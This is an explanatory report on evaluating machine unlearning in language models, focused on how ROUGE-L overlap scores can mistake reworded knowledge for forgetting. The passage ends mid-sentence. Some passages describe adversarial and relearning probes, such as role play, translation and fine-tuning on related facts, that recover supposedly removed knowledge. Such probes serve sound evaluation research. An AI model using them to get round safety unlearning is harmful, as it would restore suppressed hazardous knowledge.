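# ROUGE and text-overlap scoring of answers from unlearned language models

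## What unlearning is meant to remove, and where text overlap is used to check it

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses part of what it learned and keeps the rest. This report covers large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which write text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers train them on enormous collections of text from the web, some of which belongs to other people or concerns them. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, trace much of the interest in unlearning to law. Article 17 of the GDPR, the European data protection regulation, lets individuals demand the erasure of their personal data, and the New York Times has sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. Safety is another motive, since a model may also have learned things that would help someone make a weapon.

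The clean way to remove a document's influence is to delete the document and train a new model from scratch. For a large model this is too expensive to do often, and deletion requests keep arriving. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of two people who ask for erasure 31 days apart. The GDPR allows 30 days for each request, so the developer cannot handle both at once. Finding everything to delete is also hard, because a model's memory of a single fact may come from many documents. *RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) compares the search for them to looking for a needle in a haystack. Most unlearning methods therefore start from the finished model and change it with a short extra round of training. The simplest, gradient ascent, reverses the training step on the unwanted text, which makes that text less probable.

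The questions or texts whose content should be gone form the forget set, and those whose content should survive form the retain set. The altered model is the unlearned model. The model one would ideally have is the retain-only model, which never saw the forget set in training. Ren and colleagues write the task as an optimisation:

p_u = argmin D(p, p*)

Here p* is the output distribution of the retain-only model (the probability it gives each possible answer), D is some measure of distance between two distributions, and p ranges over the distributions that the unlearning method can reach. In Lee and colleagues' version of this requirement, the unlearned model should get about the same value as the retain-only model on any metric. The right score on the forget set is therefore whatever a model that never learned the material would get, which need not be zero.

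Training a retain-only model takes the large amount of compute that unlearning is meant to save. Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) conclude in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* that, for this reason and because outside auditors have no access to the training data, such a model generally cannot serve as a direct reference for large language models. Experimenters get around this by teaching a model the forget set themselves. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, divide the field's benchmarks (shared test sets with fixed scoring) by whether researchers do this. With TOFU and MUSE, researchers first fine-tune a model on new material (train it a little further), then try to remove that material. They can make a reference model with little compute by fine-tuning a second model without the forget set. With WMDP and RWKU, researchers work on off-the-shelf models,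 for which nobody has a retain-only version.

To check the result, researchers usually ask the unlearned model a question from the forget set and compare its one generated answer with a stored reference answer. They often score the match with ROUGE-L, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference answer is "The capital of France is Paris," a reply in exactly these words scores 1, and a reply that shares none of them scores 0. Some studies divide the length of the shared sequence by the length of the reference (recall), while others combine recall with the share of the model's answer that the sequence covers (F1).

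### A wording, a fact or an ability

Qiu and colleagues divide unlearning requests into those that target particular text sequences and those that target everything about an entity, which may be a person, a book, or something abstract such as a bias or a capability. For scoring, it is more useful to distinguish between wording, facts and abilities. A novelist may want a model to stop reproducing her pages. A private person may want it to stop giving his birthplace, in whatever words. A developer may want a model to be of no use for a hazardous task, an ability that isn't written down in any one sentence. A request about one text can involve more than one of these targets. Lee and colleagues, for example, imagine an author who wants the Harry Potter books unlearned and expects the model neither to copy the text nor to answer questions about the story.

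Text overlap directly measures whether a model reproduces particular wording. For the verbatim part of MUSE, Lee and colleagues give the model the opening tokens of a passage from the forget set, let it continue, and compute the ROUGE-L F1 between its continuation and the original, averaged over all passages. The passages come from BBC news articles published after August 2023 and from the Harry Potter novels. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on a small scale. They took 15 chunks of 80 words from *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix*, cut each in half, and scored the model's attempt at the second half with ROUGE-L F1. Both tests measure how many of the same words appear in the same order, which is what a rights holder objects to. A continuation that retells the scene in different words gets a low score, which is mostly appropriate, although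 a rights holder may well object to a close paraphrase too.

Even here, a low score is evidence only about one output to one prompt. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 write generic facts about Harry Potter, Ron Weasley and Hermione Granger, made sure that these contained no text from the excerpt, and fine-tuned the unlearned models on them. Overlap with the original passages rose well above the unlearned level, most clearly for models unlearned with gradient ascent or negative preference optimisation, a gentler related method. The earlier low scores had accurately measured what the models wrote, but they were poor evidence that the passages were no longer stored.

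Using text overlap to check whether a fact has been removed requires an extra assumption. Many sentences can state that Paris is the capital of France, and the reference answer is only one of them. A low score shows that the model did not produce that sentence or something close to it. Concluding that the model no longer has the fact assumes that a model with the fact would have worded it much as the reference does. How safe this assumption is depends on the model's history and the form of the reference answer, and the benchmarks differ in both.

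When unlearning is meant to remove an ability, a low overlap score is very weak evidence that the ability is gone. A request for help with a complicated task has many useful answers, and two good ones may share hardly any phrases. Jin and colleagues say they built their benchmark on knowledge about people partly because it is clearer what should be removed there than with targets such as hazardous knowledge.

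In all three cases, Ren and colleagues distinguish removal, after which the knowledge is no longer in the model, from suppression, after which the model still encodes the knowledge but does not output it. They suggest that data protection law may require removal, while a filter for harmful knowledge may need only suppression. Any score computed from generated answers, including ROUGE-L, primarily tests for suppression.

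### How the fact benchmarks use ROUGE

Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, used invented facts so that they would know where a model's knowledge of them came from. They had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 question-answer pairs for each, and fine-tuned models on all 4,000 pairs. They used the pairs for 2, 10 or 20 of these authors as the forget set. They score the model's greedy answer, produced by taking the most probable token at every step, by its ROUGE-L recall against the stored answer. They write that recall "acts as a surrogate for accuracy" because it allows the phrasing to differ slightly from the reference.

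The word "slightly" matters because fine-tuning had taught the models one particular phrasing of each answer, and before unlearning they kept to it. The overlap score of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, rose from 0.36 before fine-tuning to 0.98 after it, and that of Microsoft's smaller Phi-1.5 rose from 0.44 to 0.87. In such a model, overlap and correctness are closely linked. Unlearning then lowers the probability of that phrasing, so there is much less reason to expect any remaining knowledge to appear in the same words. In discussing earlier work, Maini and colleagues write that the same answer can be described in many ways and that ROUGE therefore gives an incomplete picture. The models also got more than a third of the available overlap before fine-tuning, when they had not been trained on anything about the authors.

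TOFU reports two summary scores, and ROUGE contributes only to model utility, which measures how well the model keeps what it should retain. Model utility combines ROUGE-L recall, the probability the model gives the correct answer, and the truth ratio, each computed on three sets of questions: the retain set, real authors and world facts. The truth ratio compares the average probability of several wrong answers with that of a paraphrased correct one (for example, "Lyon is France's capital" with "Paris is France's capital"). Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine resulting values, which Maini and colleagues preferred to the ordinary mean because a single very low value reduces it sharply. If eight of the values were 0.9 and the ninth 0.1, the harmonic mean would be about 0.48 and the ordinary mean 0.81. A very low ROUGE score on the retain set alone can therefore greatly reduce a model's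 utility, whether the model has lost the facts or merely words them differently. Maini and colleagues still have a good reason to include ROUGE, because without it the score would miss a model whose generated answers are badly degraded but which still gives the correct sequence a high probability.

The other number, forget quality, is computed from the truth ratio alone. Maini and colleagues compare the truth ratios of the unlearned model and the retain-only model on the forget set using a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could come from the same distribution. A high p-value counts as good forgetting. They decided against using absolute scores, noting that two answers with the same low ROUGE score may be very different.

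Forget-set ROUGE remained in use, sometimes with the score of a model retrained only on the retain set as the target. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) presents as a strength of its method that its forget-set ROUGE was closest to the retrained model's when 5% or 10% of the TOFU authors were to be forgotten. The competing methods scored much lower and would have ranked higher if lower scores were simply treated as better, but the paper attributes their low scores to answers that were mostly nonsense.

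The question-answering part of MUSE follows the same plan with real text. MUSE splits the news articles and novels into excerpts, uses GPT-4 to write question-answer pairs for each, and reports the average ROUGE score between the model's answers and the stored ones. It tests utility with the same measure on the retain set. Many of the stored answers are short phrases. When the question is which position a British member of parliament has been appointed to, the reference answer is "The SNP's new treasurer", and an answer can hardly convey that without most of those words. When the question is what Aunt Petunia tells her son, the reference answer is her line from the novel, so the fact is the wording itself. The extra assumption is much safer for answers like these than for TOFU's full sentences.

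MUSE also includes a membership inference attack, which uses how well the model predicts a text, rather than the answers it gives, to make a statistical guess about whether that text was in the training data. MUSE tested eight unlearning methods. Most reduced both verbatim copying and correct answering to some degree, but only one avoided severe leakage on this check. A model can therefore do well on both overlap measures while its predictions still reveal that it trained on the forget set, sometimes because it predicts that text abnormally badly.

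RWKU relies most heavily on ROUGE. Jin and colleagues chose 200 famous people as targets and supply only the target's name and the original model, with no forget or retain corpus. They use ROUGE-L recall to score 13,131 probes, which consist of fill-in-the-blank sentences from Wikipedia, direct questions, and adversarial questions that try to elicit the knowledge, for example through role play or a hint about the person. Another 11,379 probes test neighbouring knowledge that the model should keep. A model told to forget Stephen King should no longer correctly answer who wrote *The Shining*, but it should still correctly answer who plays Jack Torrance in the film. Because the people are famous and the training data is unavailable, there is no retain-only model to compare against, so Jin and colleagues treat lower scores on the forget probes as better.

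Two of their results on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 show how much depends on that reading. The original model scored 76.4 out of 100 on the direct questions and 85.9 on the blanks. After fine-tuning to reply "I do not know the answer" to questions about the person, it scored 13.4 on the questions but still 72.7 on the blanks. The lowest question score of any method, 1.9, came from a prompt instructing the model to behave as if the knowledge were gone. This was the best forgetting in the experiment by ROUGE-L recall, but it is pure suppression in Ren and colleagues' terms because the prompt doesn't change the model.

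### Hazardous knowledge

The best-known benchmark for abilities does not compare text. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) contains 4,157 four-option multiple-choice questions, collected from experts in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, and measures the share that a model gets right. Li and colleagues chose this format because it is automatic and already common in tests of language models. It has no reference sentence to match, so the wording of an answer does not affect the score. However, the questions are only a proxy for dangerous knowledge. For safety reasons, they cover its precursors, neighbours and components and leave out the most sensitive material. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help with malicious use, but that one with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, since it may be unable to combine the pieces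 into a sequence of steps.

Hu and colleagues removed the answer choices from 70 WMDP questions to see what a model would write without them. GPT-4 rated each answer from 1 to 10, acting as a model judge, a second language model that assesses answers in place of a word count. One model, Zephyr-7B, averaged 5.92 before unlearning, 1.67 after gradient ascent, and 5.2 after further fine-tuning on harmless public information about related topics. The scale covers quality and relevance, so a fluent wrong answer might also score points. For a third task, suppressing particular names, they used neither ROUGE-L nor a model judge and only checked whether the name appeared in the output. They chose the metric to suit each target and used ROUGE-L only for copied text.

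The choice of test can determine whether unlearning appears reversible. Hu and colleagues tried to reverse RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal representation of hazardous text at one chosen layer. RMU looked easy to reverse when they tested with multiple-choice questions, but with sentence completions they could not effectively bring the knowledge back.

### Current practice

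Dorna and colleagues describe TOFU, MUSE and WMDP as the three most cited and used benchmarks. Their software, which many later experiments use, includes ROUGE among its standard metrics for both copied text and questions, although in their own tests ROUGE only imperfectly separated models with the knowledge from models without it. Papers from 2026 still report ROUGE, and *EvoMU* (Batorski and Swoboda, 2026) uses it to guide a search for better unlearning objectives. A language model proposes formulas for the objective, the system trains a model with each, and the best-scoring formulas become the starting point for the next round. Half of the selection score is for forgetting, and it averages terms such as one minus the ROUGE score and one minus the probability of the forget-set answers.

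That score is highest when the overlap is zero. With 5% of the TOFU authors to forget, the original model has a forget-set ROUGE-L of 0.96 and the retain-only model 0.39 (Batorski and Swoboda print one minus these values). The winning formula lowers it to 0.00, as does gradient difference, an older method that combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. Negative preference optimisation ends at 0.27. If unlearning is defined as closeness to the retain-only model, 0.27 is a better result than 0.00, but the selection score is higher for 0.00.

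*Decouple to Forget* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses ROUGE-L for the retain set, where its method reaches 0.83 on TOFU, and reports a "knowledge forget rate" of 0.89 as its headline figure for the forget set. Overlap is an awkward measure of forgetting here because the method is meant to remove only the sensitive facts that an answer adds to its question, while keeping the original answer's style and harmless content. A perfect result would still share many words with the reference.

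Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, start from the related observation that names, dates and quantities carry the targeted knowledge, while function words and sentence patterns would appear anyway. For their evaluation on TOFU and RWKU, they cite earlier work in which models that seemed to have forgotten information still produced it when questions were reworded. They adopt that work's method of asking each question in several paraphrases, having a judge assess the meaning of the answers, and scoring the model on the worst case. Evaluation has changed less for hazardous knowledge. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses WMDP's papers and documents as the forget set and Wikitext, a collection of general text, as the retain set, and still measures forgetting by multiple-choice accuracy.

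## How ROUGE-L is calculated and which settings change it

Chin-Yew Lin published ROUGE in 2004, in *ROUGE: a Package for Automatic Evaluation of Summaries*, as a cheap substitute for human graders. It measures how much wording a program's summary of a news article shares with summaries written by people. The name stands for Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation and covers a family of scores, including ROUGE-L. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, and ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words.

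Lin designed ROUGE to score summaries, which differ from the answers in unlearning tests. In 2004 the Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), yearly contests for summarisation programs, asked for 100-word summaries, which graders compared with several written by people. A summary of that length holds many facts and is based on the same article as the human summaries, so they tend to share names and phrases. One wrong word in a hundred barely affects the summary's quality or its score. In an unlearning test the text is often a single sentence, there is usually one reference answer, and one word can decide whether the answer is right.

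### From two sentences to a number

Delete any words you like from a sentence without moving the others, and what remains is a subsequence of it. "The capital is Paris" is a subsequence of "The capital of France is Paris", and "Paris is the capital" isn't. The longest common subsequence of two texts is the longest sequence of words that is a subsequence of both. If it has L words, the reference has m and the model's answer has n, then:

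recall = L / m

precision = L / n

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2L / (m + n)

Recall falls when the answer lacks words that the reference has, and precision falls when the answer has words that the reference lacks.

Finding L by trying every subsequence would take far too long for anything but short texts, so the software fills in a table instead. Google Cloud's *Evaluate Summarization*, a tutorial, gives the rule. Let C(i, j) be the length of the longest common subsequence of the first i words of the answer and the first j words of the reference. Then:

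- C(i, j) = 0 if i or j is 0
- C(i, j) = C(i−1, j−1) + 1 if word i of the answer and word j of the reference are the same
- C(i, j) = the larger of C(i−1, j) and C(i, j−1) if they differ

If the two words match, the cell's value is one more than the value diagonally up and to the left. Otherwise, it is the larger of the value directly above and the value directly to the left. The table below has the reference "The capital of France is Paris" along the top and the answer "Paris is the capital of France" down the side, without capital letters or full stops.

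| | the | capital | of | france | is | paris |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **paris** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **is** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **the** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **capital** | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| **of** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **france** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The bottom right cell gives L = 4, for "the capital of france". Both sentences have six words, so recall, precision and F1 are all 4/6, or 0.67. The answer also contains "is" and "Paris", but they don't add to L because they come before "the capital of France" in the answer and after it in the reference.

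Lin gave an example of this weakness. Against the reference "police killed the gunman", the sentences "the gunman kill police" and "the gunman police killed" both score 2/4 on ROUGE-L. The first makes the gunman the killer, while the second is clumsy but keeps the original event. ROUGE-L counts only one longest common subsequence, so the second sentence gets credit for "the gunman" or "police killed", but not both. ROUGE-2 scores the second sentence higher because it shares two pairs of neighbouring words with the reference, while the first shares only one.

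### Three answers about Paris

In *Unlearning That Lasts*, Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) showed how brittle ROUGE-L is by comparing three answers with the reference "The capital of France is Paris." Human readers and a model judge both rated two of the answers correct, and the third named Marseille. The first column of scores below gives their figures, and the others give scores recalculated with different settings.

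| Answer | Correct? | ROUGE-L, Singh and colleagues | ROUGE-L, lowercase, no punctuation | The same, without "the", "of" and "is" | ROUGE-1, lowercase, no punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France. | yes | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Of France, Paris is the capital. | yes | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| The capital of France is Marseille. | no | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

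Each answer is as long as the reference, so recall, precision and F1 agree throughout.

The published scores can be reproduced only if the software is case-sensitive and leaves commas attached to the preceding word. In "Paris is the capital of France", "the" does not match "The", so the longest shared sequence is "capital of France", three words out of six. In "Of France, Paris is the capital", "Of" does not match "of" and "France," does not match "France". The remaining matches, "Paris", "is" and "capital", appear in the reverse order in the reference, so only one of them can count. The final full stop must have been removed before the comparison, because otherwise "France." would not match "France" and the first answer would score 0.33.

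Lowercasing the text and removing punctuation raises the scores of the two correct answers to 0.67 and 0.50. The Marseille answer stays at 0.83 because it differs from the reference by one word, which this cleaning does not change, so the wrong answer still scores highest. Anyone reading these scores as a measure of forgetting would conclude that a model that says Marseille remembers the fact better than one that says Paris.

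Dropping the three function words makes all three answers tie. ROUGE-1, which ignores word order, ranks the correct answers first, but it would also give a perfect score to "France is the capital of Paris". ROUGE-L gives that sentence 0.67 because it shares "the capital of Paris" with the reference, and this is the same score it gives the correct answer "Paris is the capital of France".

### Two packages with nearly the same name

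According to their footnote, these figures were calculated with *Rouge*, a free Python package on PyPI, the public index of Python packages. RWKU uses it too. According to its documentation, the package is independent of the official ROUGE script and its results may differ slightly. The documentation lists no option for case, punctuation or stemming (cutting words back to their stems before comparing them, so that "killed" and "kill" count as the same word).

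The sample calculation in the package's PyPI documentation shows that repeated words count only once, which departs from the formulas above. The answer has 44 words, 36 of them distinct, and the reference has 49 distinct words. The printed ROUGE-L precision is 0.528 (19/36) and the recall is 0.388 (19/49). A comma that stands alone counts as a word, but full stops don't count, because the package splits the text into sentences there. Counting repeated words once makes no difference for a one-sentence answer without repeats, but it matters when a model has collapsed into repeating itself. Against the reference "Paris", the answer "Paris Paris Paris Paris" has a precision of 1 under this rule and 0.25 under the usual one.

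The other common package is rouge_score, documented in Google's *Python ROUGE Implementation*. Google wrote it to reproduce the results of Lin's original Perl program. According to the documentation, some other Python versions give different results. The package lowercases the text and replaces every character except the letters a to z and digits with a space. Stemming is optional, and Hugging Face's wrapper for the package leaves it off by default. Lightning AI's *ROUGE Score* imitates rouge_score and has the same default. The published evaluation code for TOFU and MUSE also uses rouge_score, and TOFU's code turns stemming on.

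These small differences can change a score completely when the reference is short. If the stored answer is "Paris" and the model replies "Paris, of course.", recall is 1 with rouge_score but 0 with the rouge package, which treats "Paris," and "Paris" as different words. A wrong number can also get credit. Because rouge_score splits "1,200" into "1" and "200", a model that answers "1,300" gets half the credit, where the rouge package would give none. Accented letters are also removed by rouge_score ("José" becomes "jos"), which is harmless unless the model leaves out the accent, in which case the names don't match. Neither package would match the stored answer "73s", from a dataset that Singh and colleagues built, with "73 seconds".

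Stemming usually raises the score. Google Cloud's tutorial compares "police killed the gunman" with "police kill the gunman", which share three of their four words and score 0.75. With stemming they score 1. The facts in these benchmarks are often names, dates and numbers, which stemming rarely affects, so it mainly raises the credit for the words around them.

Lin's program could also remove stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of") before scoring, an option that Google's programmers left out. Lin's list of about 600 stop words included numbers and the names of days and months, so with this option on, scoring could leave out a date or number that the model was supposed to forget.

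Google's package also offers two versions of ROUGE-L, and papers rarely specify which one they use. The plain version treats the answer as one string of words. The summary-level version splits both texts at line breaks, compares each reference sentence with each answer sentence, and counts the reference words matched in any comparison. Suppose the reference is "The capital of France is Paris" and a model replies "Paris." and, on a new line, "It is the capital of France." The plain version matches "the capital of France", four of the six reference words. The summary-level version also matches "Paris", which gives five of six, or 0.83. Word order matters only within a sentence in this version, so adding or removing a line break can change an answer's score, here by about 0.17.

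These differences in settings mostly don't affect comparisons within one study, where every model is scored with the same code. Comparisons across benchmarks are unreliable, because a ROUGE-L recall of 0.4 on RWKU and one of 0.4 on TOFU are based on different rules about what counts as the same word. Even within a study, scores can mislead if unlearning changes how a model punctuates or capitalises. For example, a model that starts writing "paris" instead of "Paris" scores lower under the rouge package even though it has lost no knowledge.

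### Choices outside the software

Researchers also have to choose between recall and F1, and here the history of summarisation is instructive. The original program combines the two with a weight α:

F = precision × recall / ((1 − α) × precision + α × recall)

This equals recall at α = 0, precision at α = 1, and F1 at α = 0.5, the program's default. According to the documentation of another Python package on GitHub, the DUC contests used α = 0 and a hard limit on summary length. The limit made recall a fair measure because a program could not raise its score by writing more. TOFU and RWKU also use recall but have no comparable limit, only a cap on how much text the model may generate. The verbatim test in MUSE uses F1, which falls as an answer gets longer, even if every added word is true.

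The cap on output length varies by dataset. For their dataset of Less Prominent Facts (LPF), Singh and colleagues stop the model after 50 tokens because the stored answers are single words or short phrases, such as "Bridget Bishop" for the first person executed in the Salem witch trials. For RWKU, they keep that benchmark's own settings. A low cap can cut off a long answer before it reaches the fact, while a high cap gives the model more chances to match words in the reference by accident.

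Then there is the number of answers per question. Maini and colleagues take one greedy answer for TOFU. Other researchers draw several answers at random, which can bring out a fact that the most probable answer omits. One can also vary the question. Singh and colleagues have other language models rewrite each forget question, 15 times for LPF and 9 times for RWKU, and ask each version both alone and after three unrelated question-answer pairs from the retain set. They count a fact as forgotten only if the model fails every time. In their notation, with N questions, k versions of each, and an indicator I that is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

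worst-case accuracy = (1/N) × Σ over questions i of max over versions j of I(i, j)

This figure cannot fall as k grows. On RWKU's direct questions, the accuracy of the original Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, rises from 61.1% with the benchmark's own questions to 78.6% in the worst case. After negative preference optimisation it rises from 24.4% to 50.4%, and after gradient difference from 0.0% to 22.1%. A model judge marked the answers in both conditions, so the gap comes from the questions and the way the results are combined, not from ROUGE. One could take the same maximum over ROUGE scores, but then a single wrong answer that copies the sentence frame would be enough to make a forgotten fact look remembered.

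Averaging over questions also hides how the scores are distributed. A mean ROUGE-L recall of 0.5 on a forget set may come from a model that recites half of the answers word for word and says nothing relevant to the rest, or from one that structures every answer like the reference but gets the content wrong. Only the first model has leaked any of the forget set. Google's package can compute a confidence interval around the mean by bootstrap resampling, which recalculates the mean on many random redraws of the scored answers. This interval only describes how much the mean would vary with a different draw of questions, so it doesn't help distinguish the two models.

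### Fact words and frame words

The structure of the France example makes the size of the error predictable. A reference answer of m words contains f fact words, which give the information the question asks for, and m − f frame words around them. In "The capital of France is Paris", "Paris" is the fact word and the other five words are the frame, so m = 6 and f = 1.

Take a model that copies the frame and puts something else in place of the fact, with no fact word among the replacements. The frame words remain in their original order, so the longest common subsequence has m − f words, and

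recall of a wrong answer in the right frame = (m − f) / m

Now take a model that gives only the fact, in one or two words and without a frame. The shared sequence has f words, and

recall of a bare correct answer = f / m

For the toy sentence, these are 5/6 for "The capital of France is Marseille" and 1/6 for "Paris". The wrong answer outscores the right one whenever f is less than half of m, which is nearly always true when the stored answer is a full sentence. Yes-or-no questions are an extreme case, and Singh and colleagues point out that TOFU has many of them. If the reference is "Yes, her books are available in other languages", the only fact word is "Yes". The reply "No, her books are not available in other languages" scores 7/8, and a plain "Yes" scores 1/8.

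Under F1, a wrong answer that replaces the fact with the same number of words still scores (m − f)/m. The bare correct answer gets some credit for being short and scores 2f/(m + f), which is 0.29 for "Paris". The two scores are equal when f/m = √2 − 1, so the wrong answer scores higher when the fact makes up less than about 41% of the reference, compared with 50% under recall.

A sound score would give the wrong answer 0 and the bare correct one 1. The wrong answer is therefore too high by (m − f)/m, and the correct one is too low by 1 − f/m, which is the same quantity. False retention and false forgetting are thus equally large for any given reference, and both equal the share of frame words in it. What decides which of them dominates a benchmark result is how often the model writes each sort of answer. Let w be the share of questions on which it gives a wrong answer in the right frame,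 and c the share on which it gives the bare correct fact. Suppose it answers the other questions either in the exact words of the reference or with something wrong that shares no words with it, which ROUGE-L scores properly. If the references all have the same m and f, then

mean recall − true share of correct answers = (w − c) × (m − f) / m

When w is larger than c, false retention outweighs false forgetting and the mean overestimates what the model knows. When c is larger, the mean underestimates it. With references like the toy sentence, a model might give 40 wrong answers in the right frame, 10 bare correct answers and 50 answers that share nothing with the reference. Its mean recall would be 0.35, although only 10% of its answers are correct. If w and c are equal, the answers counted in w and c are still scored wrongly, but the errors cancel and the mean is correct.

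The value of w is likely to be large when researchers have trained a model on the reference sentences and unlearning then damages the names and dates but leaves the sentence patterns intact. This could easily happen with TOFU. The value of c is likely to be large when the model phrases answers in its own way, or when unlearning has changed its phrasing but left the facts intact. Both errors shrink as the frame gets shorter. If the reference is "Bridget Bishop", every word is a fact word, so m equals f, and a wrong name scores 0 while the right one scores 1. Fill-in-the-blank questions, where the reference is only the missing words, come close to this.

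The formulas cover simple cases, and real answers differ from these in two ways. A wrong answer often keeps part of the fact. If the reference is "She was born on 12 May 1990", with three fact words out of seven, an answer that changes only the day to the 14th scores 6/7, while the formula gives 4/7 for a completely different date. A correct answer may also state the fact in words that are partly or wholly missing from the reference. One stored answer in LPF is "United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS)", which has ten words, all of them fact words. The reply "UNCLOS" is correct and complete, but rouge_score gives it a recall of only 0.1. The rouge package gives it 0 because it leaves the brackets attached to the word in the reference.

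## False forgetting: the right fact in different words

A correct and complete answer can get a low score, as the bare replies "Paris" and "UNCLOS" do. The table below gives the scores for these and similar cases under the rules of rouge_score without stemming. The treaty and the "73s" come from the LPF dataset, and the other answers are toy examples.

| What differs | Stored answer | Correct reply | Recall | F1 |
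|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word order | Stephen King wrote The Shining. | The Shining was written by Stephen King. | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Synonyms | Her father was a doctor. | Her dad worked as a physician. | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Abbreviation | United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) | UNCLOS | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Other name | United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) | The Law of the Sea Convention | 0.50 | 0.63 |
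| Number format | 73s | Seventy-three seconds | 0 | 0 |
| Date format | 12 May 1990 | May 12, 1990 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| No frame | The capital of France is Paris. | It's Paris. | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Language | The capital of France is Paris. | La capitale de la France est Paris. | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Language and alphabet | The capital of France is Paris. | Столица Франции — Париж. | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, the longest shared sequence can contain "Stephen King" or "The Shining" but not both, because the reply has them in the opposite order.

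The effect of a synonym on the score depends on where it falls. If the reference answer is "Her father was a doctor", the reply "Her father was a physician" gets a recall of 0.80. But "Her father was a lawyer" also gets 0.80, so all of the credit comes from the other four words. If the reference answer is just "doctor", the reply "physician" gets 0. Cutting reference answers down to their fact words therefore stops rewarding wrong answers, but it also removes the partial credit for a right answer that names the fact differently. Spelling differences have the same effect. LPF gives the volcano that exploded on Krakatoa in 1883 as "Perboewatan", with the old Dutch "oe", and a model that writes "Perbuwatan" scores 0.

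Numbers cause scoring errors even when the stored answer is in a more usual format. If the stored answer is "73 seconds", the correct reply "seventy-three seconds" matches one of its two words and gets a recall of 0.50, the same as the wrong reply "72 seconds".

The two translations score differently because French and English share the names "France" and "Paris". The rouge_score package removes Cyrillic letters, so it has nothing to compare in the Russian reply and would give 0 even to a Russian answer that copied a Russian reference exactly. This could matter for RWKU, whose adversarial questions include translations, as Singh and colleagues note. A model may well answer in the language of the question.

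They also say that ROUGE-L gives low scores to valid but more generic answers, which modern models often produce. It is less obvious whether these answers should count as correct. If the stored answer is "a paediatric surgeon" and the model says "a doctor", a quiz judge might reject the reply, but someone who wanted their father's profession removed would consider it a leak.

Comparing the score with a retain-only model's score does not correct these errors. The retain-only model scores 0.39 on TOFU because its guesses are worded like the reference answers. A model that still had every fact but answered in one or two words could easily score lower, and would then appear to know less than a model that never learned the material.

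### Why unlearning may make this error more common

In ordinary question answering, nothing pushes a model away from the wording of the reference. Many unlearning methods do exactly that. Gradient ascent and gradient difference both lower this quantity for each forget question x and its stored answer y:

log p(y | x) = Σ over t of log p(y_t | x, y_1 … y_(t−1))

Here y_t is the t-th token of the stored answer. The sum covers only the tokens of that string and has no term for "Paris is the capital of France" or for "Paris". Suppose each word of "The capital of France is Paris" is one token and has a probability of 0.9 given the words before it. The sentence then has a probability of 0.9⁶, or 0.53. If training lowers only the probability of the opening "The", from 0.9 to 0.01, the sentence's probability falls to about 0.006. The model will start its answer with some other word, possibly "Paris",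 and its ROUGE-L score will fall, but it would still complete "The capital of France is" correctly.

Real training is less selective than this. Gradient ascent keeps lowering the probability of every token in the string, including "Paris", and different wordings of a fact depend on many of the same parameters, so an update against one wording probably weakens others too. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) makes smaller updates as the probability of the whole string falls relative to its probability under the original model, whichever tokens caused the fall. A fact might therefore survive more easily under NPO than under gradient ascent.

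The hypothesis that facts survive unlearning in other wordings, which ROUGE-L then misses, is inferred from the form of the loss functions. Singh and colleagues describe these functions to compare how stable they are in training. Their experiments do not test the hypothesis, and some of their results count against a strong version of it. On LPF, Llama-3.2-3B correctly answered at least one version of the question for 76% of the facts before unlearning, 6% after NPO and 2% after gradient difference. A model judge marked these answers and could accept any wording, so most of the facts had not simply moved into different words. However, the stored answers consist almost entirely of fact words, such as "Bridget Bishop". Making those words improbable makes the fact improbable, and there are no surrounding words for the model to change instead. Both methods also damaged the models more generally.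 When another model compared their replies to everyday instructions with the original model's, the unlearned models had win rates of only 0.27 and 0.22, where 0.5 would mean equal quality.

The hypothesis applies less well to methods that teach the model a replacement answer. Singh and colleagues' method, JensUn, trains the model to produce "No idea", repeated and cut to the length of the stored answer. A model trained this way has a particular string to write, so there is less reason to expect it to state the old fact in different words.

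A direct test would use full-sentence references and score the same answers with both ROUGE-L and a model judge, before and after unlearning. If the hypothesis is right, judged accuracy should exceed overlap by more after unlearning than before. Another test would be to train the model against several wordings of each answer and see whether less knowledge survives. Singh and colleagues did something similar with questions, adding five rewordings of each to the training set and shortening training to keep the total compute equal. The share of facts that survived fell from 19% to 12% for RMU but rose from 3% to 6% for NPO, and they concluded that unlearning worked about equally well with and without the rewordings.

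### The Erasure Illusion

In *The Erasure Illusion*, Jia, Li and colleagues (2025) examined the related question of whether a model that appears to have forgotten a text has also forgotten what it learned from it. They focus on copyright and safety, where requests usually cover more than the exact sentences. They do not think their test is needed when someone only wants particular records deleted, as with personal data.

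Their test requires sentences that contain information from the forget set but do not resemble it. They generate these automatically, in a procedure that uses the model before unlearning:

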